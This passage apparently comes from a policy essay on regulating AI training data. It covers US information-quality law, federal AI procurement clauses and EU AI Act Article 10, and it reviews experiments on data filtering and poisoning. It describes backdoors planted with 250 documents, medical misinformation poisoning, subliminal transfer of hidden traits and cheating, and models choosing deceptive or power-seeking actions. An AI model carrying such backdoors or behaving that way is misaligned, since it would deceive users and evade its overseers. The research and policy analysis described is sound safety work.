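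This works only where the inspector can determine the right answer, such as the date of a patrol or the type of detonator. Such a count cannot establish whether the evidence in a toxicology assessment was weighed fairly. A dataset can also pass inspection and still be useless for its purpose. For example, a model trained on ten thousand accurate reports from one province may learn very little about the bombs used in another.

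Five months earlier, Stumborg and Hughes (2019) had described a more flexible approach in *RFI*, a response to a request from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They suggested breaking quality into attributes such as accuracy, completeness and currency, preferably with a numerical score for each. The scores would accompany the dataset and appear in a public or internal registry, so that potential users could judge whether the data suited their purpose. They left the choice of attributes to the people who use the data. Such a label seems better suited to training data than a single pass mark, because the same dataset may be good for one model and bad for another. It also doesn't forbid anything, although they suggested making government funding depend on meeting the standards.

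Neither version solves the problem of who would complain. The Act relies on outsiders to notice errors, but they can't see internal data, some of which are classified. Covering such data would require funding inspectors. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which publicised the 2019 proposal, thought OMB's regulatory office had too few staff to lead the work. It suggested that bodies such as the National Science Foundation start before Congress legislated.

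### The Information Quality Assurance Act

The U.S. House passed a bill that would make part of this change, the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (H.R. 6329), by 362 votes to 1 on 24 February 2026. The bill would give OMB a year to update its guidelines and agencies another year to update theirs. It covers influential information that an agency uses to write rules and public guidance, and information it publishes to explain them. For both, the agency would have to rely on the best "reasonably available" information that is fit for the purpose.

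This extension is smaller than it sounds, because OMB's guidelines already apply when an agency publicly relies on an outside study to support a regulation. It would mainly add material that shaped a decision without being published. The agency would also still decide what is influential, which is how the salt producers lost their argument at the institute.

The word "available" in the bill is useful because it would let an agency rely on imperfect evidence if nothing better was reasonably available. The atrazine petitioners, by contrast, wanted the EPA to disregard every test that nobody had validated. A company could still argue at length about which of two studies is better.

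The disclosure requirement is the more substantial change. OMB would have to direct agencies to publish the "critical factual material" behind each rule or piece of guidance, normally as open data. If the public can comment on the rule, it must also be able to comment on this material. An agency that withholds material would have to explain why and describe any steps it is taking to increase access.

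Suppose the EPA asks a language model to summarise 4,000 toxicology papers and sets a limit on a chemical partly because of the summary. The summary would probably count as critical factual material. The model's training data probably would not, because the EPA relied on the summary and never saw that data. The developer would also call the training data a trade secret, and the bill requires agencies to apply the disclosure rule consistently with the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets. In debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Subramanyam said agencies would have to publish the "models, methods, and information sources" they use, but the bill's text doesn't mention models, methods or AI.

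The bill does not cover a model that picks tax returns for audit or sorts benefit claims unless the agency uses its results to write a rule or guidance. The right to request a correction is narrower. It covers only influential information "disseminated by agencies" that they use for rules and guidance, so a person could not challenge an internal dataset until the agency had put it in the public file.

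The bill contains no express right to sue. Its disclosure requirement is an order to OMB to issue guidance to agencies. Luttig read the Act's similar structure as creating no rights for outsiders, and a court could read the bill the same way, even though disclosure might seem easier to enforce than a quality standard. The bill would probably matter in court mainly in lawsuits over agency rules, which courts already review. A company challenging a rule could argue that the agency had ignored its own updated guidelines.

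Supporters argue that agencies often regulate on poor information. Representative Timmons told the House that courts strike down rules every year for this reason. That supports the case for better information, but it is also evidence that existing law catches some of the failures. The Data Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that promotes open data, likes the requirement that evidence suit its intended use. Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate. The bill authorises no additional money, so agencies would have to organise and publish their evidence with the staff they have.

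The bill's large majority is weak evidence that it will become law, because a similar version passed the House by 377 to 4 in the previous Congress and was never enacted. The current bill lapses unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Federal data for training, and the data behind federal models

Other proposals aim to get more federal data into AI models. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to fund making federal datasets available in "AI-ready formats" for training. USAFacts, a group that publishes government statistics, welcomed the request. H.R. 9341, the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, would have NIST write guidelines for agencies preparing such datasets. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in 2026, after amending it to require that the guidelines align with privacy law.

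Those guidelines would be voluntary, but a related Senate bill from Ted Budd and Andy Kim would have the White House science office make sure agencies implement NIST's guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026).

The Act would cover an AI-ready dataset once an agency released it to the public. It would not cover a dataset shared only with a contractor, because OMB excluded that kind of distribution. Either way, a company that had already trained on the data would have no duty to obtain a corrected version. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* proposes letting AI systems fetch figures directly from official databases, along with notes on what the figures mean. A system that looks up the unemployment rate when someone asks for it would then get a correction as soon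 as the agency made one. This would help with statistics, but not with what the model has learned from other text.

Congress has also considered data held inside government. A 2024 text before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee expressly named data used for "testing, training, and operation of artificial intelligence." It would have produced recommended practices for keeping those data reliable and fit for purpose, but no enforceable standard.

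OMB's rules are stricter for "high-impact AI", meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on people's rights, health or access to services. Agencies must write an impact assessment for each system, and it must consider whether the data are good enough and suitable.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an audit of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The auditors examined the documents for five AI use cases. One had documents describing numerous testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. Managers said their staff had checked the data, and the auditors accepted that checks had taken place. The managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably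 improve decisions about risk, but the inspector general found that they "did not prioritize" writing the procedures down or standardising them.

Without the missing paperwork, nobody can repeat the checks or find out what they missed, though its absence doesn't prove that the data were bad. Five cases are also too few to say much about the whole tax service. The inspector general recommended standard procedures for judging data quality and a written record that the data suit each use. Bracken reports that the service agreed with the recommendations and said it had put them into effect.

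The auditors could ask for records that the public can't see. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research. A taxpayer can't file a complaint about the training data of a system whose existence is secret. IRS policy directs officials to keep an inventory of the data used to develop and test AI, which at least gives an auditor a starting point.

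### The order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

When agencies buy AI, the government can set terms as a customer without waiting for Congress. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) says the order aims to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", among which the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion.

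That December, Russell Vought, by then OMB's director, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) quotes the order's two principles. Truth-seeking means that a language model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means the model is a nonpartisan tool. Its developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

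Both principles apply to outputs, so a developer could train on a collection full of propaganda and still comply if the finished model answered accurately and evenly. The wording about intention also makes it unclear whether a political slant would count if a model picked it up from the web without anyone meaning it to. The Department of Energy removed that uncertainty in its own contracts, under which a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the developer intended.

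It makes sense to regulate outputs because they are what civil servants will read, and an agency can test them without seeing the training data. Many agencies buy AI through resellers, who may not know what data it was trained on. But testers can try only a small share of the questions people will ask.

The usual test for neutrality uses prompt pairs, two requests that differ in one political detail. A tester might ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then against it, and compare how willing, thorough and respectful the answers are. This measures even treatment but not accuracy. If one party makes a true claim and the other a false one, a model that endorses both passes the neutrality test but fails at truth-seeking, while a model that judges both correctly may look biased.

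Vought's memorandum does not specify whose account of the facts a tester should use. Two officials could therefore disagree about a model's answer on vaccines and autism, with one failing it based on the CDC's rewritten page and the other passing it based on the studies that support it.

### What a vendor must show

The Vought memorandum has two levels of disclosure. Every agency buying a language model must ask for at least:

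- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card, system card or data card, meaning a summary of the model, the product around it or its data
- instructions or other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

According to the memorandum, vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card, so an agency may well receive nothing specifically about the data. If the planned use requires more information, the agency can ask what the developer did during training that affects factual accuracy, which outputs the developer's filters block, how the model scored on tests for bias, and whether any training took place abroad. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as the model's weights (its learned parameters).

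The requirements are looser for models that an agency builds itself. The agency must consider whether to apply the principles, and OMB expects it to document how it trained and evaluated the model. These requirements cover the internal training that the Act does not, but again they set no standard for the data.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a full contract clause, issued in May 2026, that comes closer to regulating training data. The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs, including "curated data sources". It must describe the data's characteristics "where reasonably knowable". It must also give advance notice of material changes to its training sources likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety, but only as far as it knows of and can disclose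 those changes.

"Curated" isn't defined, and almost every developer filters its data somehow, so this promise would be hard to break. The data card must cover data handling, privacy and security, but a developer can cover all three thoroughly without saying what text the model was trained on.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has drafted a contract clause for wider use. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the June draft as applying whenever a language model processes government data under a contract. Its duties would extend down the supply chain to developers that have no contract with the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties. That exemption could matter a great deal for training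 data, because developers often treat what their data contains as a secret.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major complaints, which included the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which lets it depart from the usual procurement regulations before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The language included some of the changes that industry groups had asked for and was to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some of those who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

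### What follows a breach

Purchasing rules have stronger penalties than the Act. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so they can end a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the Department of Energy clause, the department sends the contractor a written notice and gives it a set period to fix the problem at its own expense. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, stop using particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract.

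None of this requires the contractor to change its training data. The clause lists configuration changes, further training and updated documentation as possible remedies for inaccurate answers. A new system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) is much cheaper than retraining and may be enough to pass the test. This makes the rule easier to obey, but it also lets the contractor satisfy the government with a model that learned from exactly the same material as before.

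Agency staff can report bad outputs, but the clause gives no role to members of the public harmed by a wrong answer. Insiders may be able to use the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistle-blower suing on its behalf, recover money from a contractor that knowingly makes false statements to get paid. The statement must be material to payment. A contract that calls a requirement material helps show this, although the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the label alone doesn't decide the question. An employee who knew that a vendor had falsified its bias tests would have a more promising case than one who only thought the model was biased.

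The exemptions are large. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and when agencies obtain an open-source model free of charge, they only have to look into it. The Department of Energy's clause leaves out the contracts under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, where much of its AI research takes place. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, and a later president could revoke the order behind it.

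## What experiments show about changing the training data

Federal purchasing rules mostly apply to a model's answers rather than its training data. A law that regulated the data would assume that whoever controls the data controls what the model learns. Researchers can test this assumption by training several models that are identical except for one deliberate change in their data. Because such experiments are expensive, researchers run them on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the results may not all hold for larger models.

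### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model without knowledge of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text, and for the others the researchers first removed documents on that subject. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42 per cent of the main collection. A gentler version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a second program that assessed their content. This program restored nearly half of them, so the crude word list evidently catches a lot of ordinary biology.

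The researchers tested the models with questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test just by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version that scored each possible answer separately. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this version, but their general knowledge showed no visible decline.

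The effect of filtering was also hard to undo. Developers usually train a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but anyone who can modify the model can typically reverse this within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted relearning this knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. But they made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt, so a search tool could restore much of the knowledge the filter had removed.

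This is good evidence that removing data can control what a model learns. It is weaker support for a data-quality mandate, because much of the removed text was presumably sound science. OMB's guidelines would generally presume that a peer-reviewed virology paper is objective, so an accuracy rule would have kept it in. The researchers also tried adding false biology to confuse the model, but this failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess better.

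Later work removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this works better than removing whole documents, and that its advantage grows with model size. The paper also says the trend could reverse above 7 billion parameters, the largest size it tested, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

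### False medical text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of accuracy more directly. The researchers replaced small amounts of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with AI-written medical misinformation and compared the resulting models with models trained on the original text. TechSpot reports that in the first versions they replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one of three medical topics. The models then gave more harmful answers on that topic and on medical subjects whose material they had not altered.

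When the researchers reduced misinformation to 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, more than 7 per cent of answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an uncorrupted model. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that harmful content increased by 4.8 per cent at this level, which is a modest effect but would matter to a hospital.

So false text does produce false answers, as a data-quality mandate assumes. But a collection that is 99.999 per cent free of planted misinformation could still contain enough to make a measurable difference, and no agency or company has ever held ordinary information to that standard.

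The corrupted models did as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which are sets of test questions. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes this result as unexpected. The researchers had more success checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content.

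### Stories about AI

A model also learns from text about how AI systems behave. Science fiction, journalism and safety research contain many accounts of AI that deceives people or refuses to be shut down, and some researchers suspected that models were learning to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, written by other AI models. One set of these documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well.

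Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. One action was aligned, roughly what a well-behaved assistant would do, and the other was misaligned, involving something like deception or grabbing power. The percentages show how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
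| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions provide better evidence than the main ones. For each main question, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind on similar scenarios, so a model might do well simply by remembering them. They generated none for the held-out questions, and the share of misaligned answers still fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The evidence that stories of misbehaving AI do harm is weak, because adding more of them changed nothing on the held-out questions. On the main questions, the scores of 45 and 51 per cent are both close to the 50 per cent that random choice would produce.

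The most helpful documents included news articles, research papers and film plots about events that never happened. An inspector enforcing an accuracy rule would discard them first, yet adding them helped far more than removing the existing text about AI.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had trained on stories of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model that had trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. But when the researchers added such stories only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices persisted after fine-tuning. The effect of these stories on the final model therefore depended on when they appeared in training.

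In this study, one short extra stage of training with about a tenth as many synthetic documents produced nearly the same improvement as adding them throughout. This is a problem for any law that checks the data only once, before training begins, because a developer could pass the inspection and then add a small amount of text at the end.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers could afford only one training run for each dataset. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent, and the fine-tuning left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use heavily. The models trained with added stories of good behaviour also scored two to four percentage points lower on general benchmarks.

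### Toxic text that made correction easier

Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this makes a model less likely to produce toxic language, but also worse at recognising it. In one test, removing about 9 per cent of the Pile cut a combined score for producing toxic text by 18 per cent and the score for recognising it by only 1 per cent.

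Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied what happens when a developer tries to correct a model after training. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions of up to 25 per cent. They trained each version twice. Before any correction, the model with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 49.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, while the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4.

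After correction, the model trained on 4chan text had lower toxicity scores than the clean one, reversing their earlier order. One correction method, called steering, finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with toxic language and pushes against it while the model writes. With strong steering, the 4chan model scored 2.6 and the clean one 19.8. After training on human preferences between answers, the scores were 27.5 and 38.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers made little difference, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

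Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained with 4chan text. Weak steering is therefore the fairer comparison. It lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3 while making its predictions barely worse, and that score was still better than the clean model's under strong steering.

Li and colleagues think that when a model is trained on little abusive text, its representation of abuse overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs unrelated abilities. More examples would make the concept more distinct and easier to suppress. In a separate test on very small artificial models, rare features also became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. But steering worked less well once 4chan text exceeded 10 per cent of the training data. That figure comes from one small model and one forum, so developers shouldn't assume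 it applies to other models or data.

This seems to contradict the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The paper suggests that the results differ because the filters were meant to prevent different things. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't easily work it out without them. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen it to learn what to avoid. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. It implies that a legal duty to keep certain hazardous facts out of training data has better technical support than a duty to keep out offensive text. A developer who kept some forum posts to make a model easier to correct would violate the second duty, even though the model might be less toxic than one that complied.

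### When 250 documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that data poisoning takes about the same number of malicious documents for a large model as for a small one. Larger models had seemed less vulnerable because their larger training sets would dilute whatever an attacker planted. The researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

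One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked on models of every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

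A legal limit on the share of bad data does little to prevent a backdoor that needs only 250 malicious documents. Suppose a law allows 0.1 per cent of documents to be harmful, and a developer has 100 million documents, which is small for pretraining. The law then allows 100,000 harmful documents, 400 times as many as the backdoor needed. Sampling doesn't help much either. A clean sample of 299 records would suggest an error rate below 1 per cent, but a sample of that size would include one of the 250 malicious documents less than once in a thousand tries. An inspector would need to sample about 1.2 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of drawing even one, and would still have to recognise it. Sampling thresholds, which Chinese standards use, suit faults that are spread throughout a collection but are a poor defence against somebody who plants a few documents on purpose.

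The danger is easy to overstate, though. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoor survives the fine-tuning a real product goes through, and in a related test further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The number of poisoned documents needed may not always be constant either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. Its experiments compared how well poisoned and clean models predicted ordinary text, not how they responded to a hidden trigger, so both findings could be right.

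An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this with text that outsiders can add to other people's web pages. They estimated that a small share of it would pass the filters used to build a well-known open dataset. Those filters check features such as language, length, repetition and general writing quality, but not whether a claim is true, so they measure "quality" in a very different sense from OMB's guidelines.

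The same researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. The larger models were easier to clean up, although larger models had been no harder to poison in the first experiment.

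### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike a planted document, it contains nothing an inspector could see is wrong. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. They found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen, an open model with 7 billion parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the effect occurred when the teacher and student had started from the same base model.

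Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and concluded that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same background instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it did so in 12.9 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent for an untrained student.

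Subliminal learning can't be purely a product of LoRA, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported it in a model of 160 million parameters with all its parameters in training. The same paper found transfer between models that differed in their starting parameters, training text, size or architecture. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that subliminal learning can transmit more than preferences. One student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on data unrelated to letters. Other students, trained only on numbers, acquired a backdoor and tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of their games.

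*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) still calls the phenomenon brittle, which seems fair. The effect is real, but it varies a lot between models and traits, and the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait in these experiments.

Even so, it undermines the idea that a law could guarantee a good model by requiring someone to approve each item of data. A list of numbers can't be inaccurate or offensive, so no reader would object to it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) says that people can't see the patterns by inspecting the data, so researchers have to use the model itself to find them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that filtering data by its meaning may not be enough. This matters because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

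Checking provenance would be more useful here than checking quality, because a record of which model wrote the numbers might be an inspector's only warning. But provenance records wouldn't catch everything. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* cites work in which hidden traits passed through the selection of existing examples, each of which could have an accurate record of its origin.

Most proposed defences work on the model or the training process. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far training could move a student model in the direction of a known trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss on the main task. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) doesn't require knowing the trait beforehand. It was tested on one 7-billion-parameter model, and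 it assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which a backdoor is designed not to do. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait from changes in the student's parameters, without examining the training data.

### Testing the data or testing the model

These results strongly support regulating what a model does rather than its training data. A model harms people through its answers and actions, and its training data don't reliably predict either. Training on toxic text made one model easier to correct, and training on invented stories made another behave better. A model trained without text on a hazardous subject could still answer questions about it when someone supplied the text, and only a test of the finished product with its search tools would reveal this.

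A requirement to test a model's behaviour is also easier to write into law than a rule about its training data. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a novel is accurate or how many forum posts are too many. Outsiders can question a model without seeing its data, as federal buyers can, and repeat the questions after each update. A developer whose model fails can choose a fix that doesn't change the data, as in the Department of Energy's contracts.

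The main objection is that tests miss things. Alber and colleagues' corrupted models passed the standard medical benchmarks, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, concludes that benchmark performance "alone cannot serve as a primary safety signal". But this example also partly supports testing, because the harm was visible in the models' answers, and the researchers found it by checking those answers for dangerous claims. The usual exam questions were a bad test. The review recommends more testing, including with deliberate misinformation, and says that malicious instructions in documents a deployed system retrieves are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Inspecting the training data wouldn't find those instructions.

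Backdoors are a better argument for examining the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can fail to detect them, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger were four words from a list of 10,000, there would be $10^{16}$ possible sequences, too many for any tester to try. Tests can miss subliminal traits in a similar way. In the wolf experiment, a tester who left out the background instruction would have found that the student model favored wolves only slightly more than usual.

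Data records can help with this by showing that a batch of text came from an unknown supplier or that another model wrote it, which gives testers somewhere to start. They can't show what a model has learned. At present, outsiders rarely get even this information. O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers who publicly said they filtered harmful content from pretraining data, and found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering had worked. Alber and colleagues also connect their findings to calls for better provenance.

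This supports a duty to keep records more than a duty to meet a quality standard. A developer could keep a complete record of 250 malicious documents without knowing that they were malicious, and a quality inspection would probably miss them too. Once somebody discovers the attack, the developer can use the record to work out which of its models trained on those documents, but it still has to test each one for the backdoor.

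## The European Union's data rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains a data-quality mandate and a disclosure mandate, which apply to different products. Article 10 sets a standard for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data but sets no quality standard for it, so neither article stops a chatbot's developer from training on inaccurate material if the summary describes that material correctly.

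Both duties fall on the "provider", the company or other body that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The AI Act therefore applies directly to private developers, unlike the Information Quality Act.

### The standard in Article 10

Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or an industrial machine. Others are on a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, education, credit, migration and law enforcement.

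For all of these, the European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Validation data help a developer adjust a model during training, and testing data measure how well the finished model works. All three kinds of data must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible". They must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom customers will use the system, and reflect the place and setting in which it will be used. A provider can combine several datasets to meet the standard. If a system involves no training, the rules apply only to its testing data.

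Most of Article 10's data requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, much as quality does in OMB's guidelines. But a provider under the AI Act has to state that purpose before it sells the system, so an inspector can check the data against it. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, which is a good reason not to apply Article 10 to it directly.

The article does apply once another company turns such a model into a high-risk system, as Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) point out in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. That company didn't collect the model's pretraining data and usually can't inspect them. The AI Act entitles it to some documentation from the model's developer, but a description of trillions of tokens is a poor basis for showing that the data are as free of errors as possible.

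### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required datasets to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. Nobody could have complied with that literally. In medicine, for example, specialists disagree about which moles are cancerous, and no dataset includes every patient.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for datasets that were "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. *Preparing for the EU AI Act Data Governance*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, discusses this wording. Vetting is something a provider does, so an inspector could have checked the provider's records without examining the data. The final text of 2024 returned to a standard for the data themselves, but only "to the best extent possible". It kept Parliament's phrase "sufficiently representative".

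The final wording may be stricter than it looks, because "possible" doesn't mean "affordable". A company could nearly always remove a few more errors by paying three specialists to re-read every image, and the article sets no point at which it may stop. Regulators will probably accept some limit based on cost, but for now a provider can't be sure how much checking is enough. An explanatory passage of the law, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the standard to labels, which specialists are most likely to disagree about. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article still omits the qualification and describes the datasets as "free of errors", though the Commission warns that such summaries aren't binding.

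A technical standard is supposed to settle questions like these. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that the provider complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a June 2025 talk by the convenor of one of the committee's working groups, set out what Article 10 requires (Davenport, 2025). That November, the preface to Hacker and colleagues' study described progress on the key standards as slow. The dataset standard was not ready for the original deadline of August 2026, and without it each provider must decide for itself what "sufficiently" means.

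### A skin-lesion classifier with 500 images of darker skin

Suppose a company trains a program to examine photographs of skin lesions and flag possible cancer. It has 10,000 images, and 500 of them show darker skin. The program is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, so it counts as high-risk. Article 10 lists eight matters that the provider's data practices must cover, and for this product they might look like this:

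| Matter in Article 10 | What the provider would have to work out and write down |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Why the program uses photographs alone, and whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a probability |
| Collection and origin | Which clinics supplied the images, and that doctors took them to treat patients, not to train software |
| Preparation | Who labelled each lesion, and whether from a biopsy or by eye |
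| Assumptions | That the labels really measure cancer, and that users will take similar photographs |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Whether 500 images of darker skin, and the cancers among them, are enough |
| Examination for bias | How often the program misses cancer in each group |
| Measures against bias | New images, more weight on the existing ones, or a lower threshold for raising an alarm |
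| Gaps | Which skin types, ages or parts of the body are missing, and how to fill them |

Whether 5 per cent is "sufficiently representative" depends partly on where the company sells the program. But the program could fail badly even in a country where exactly 5 per cent of patients have darker skin. Say one lesion in ten is cancerous, and the company keeps a fifth of its images for testing. The test set then contains 190 cancers on lighter skin and 10 on darker skin. If the program finds a share $s_L$ of the cancers on lighter skin and $s_D$ of those on darker skin, its overall detection rate is

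$$s = 0.95\,s_L + 0.05\,s_D$$

If 5 per cent of skin cancers in a test set are on darker skin, a program that finds half of those and 90 per cent of the cancers on lighter skin will find 88 per cent overall. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect the difference.

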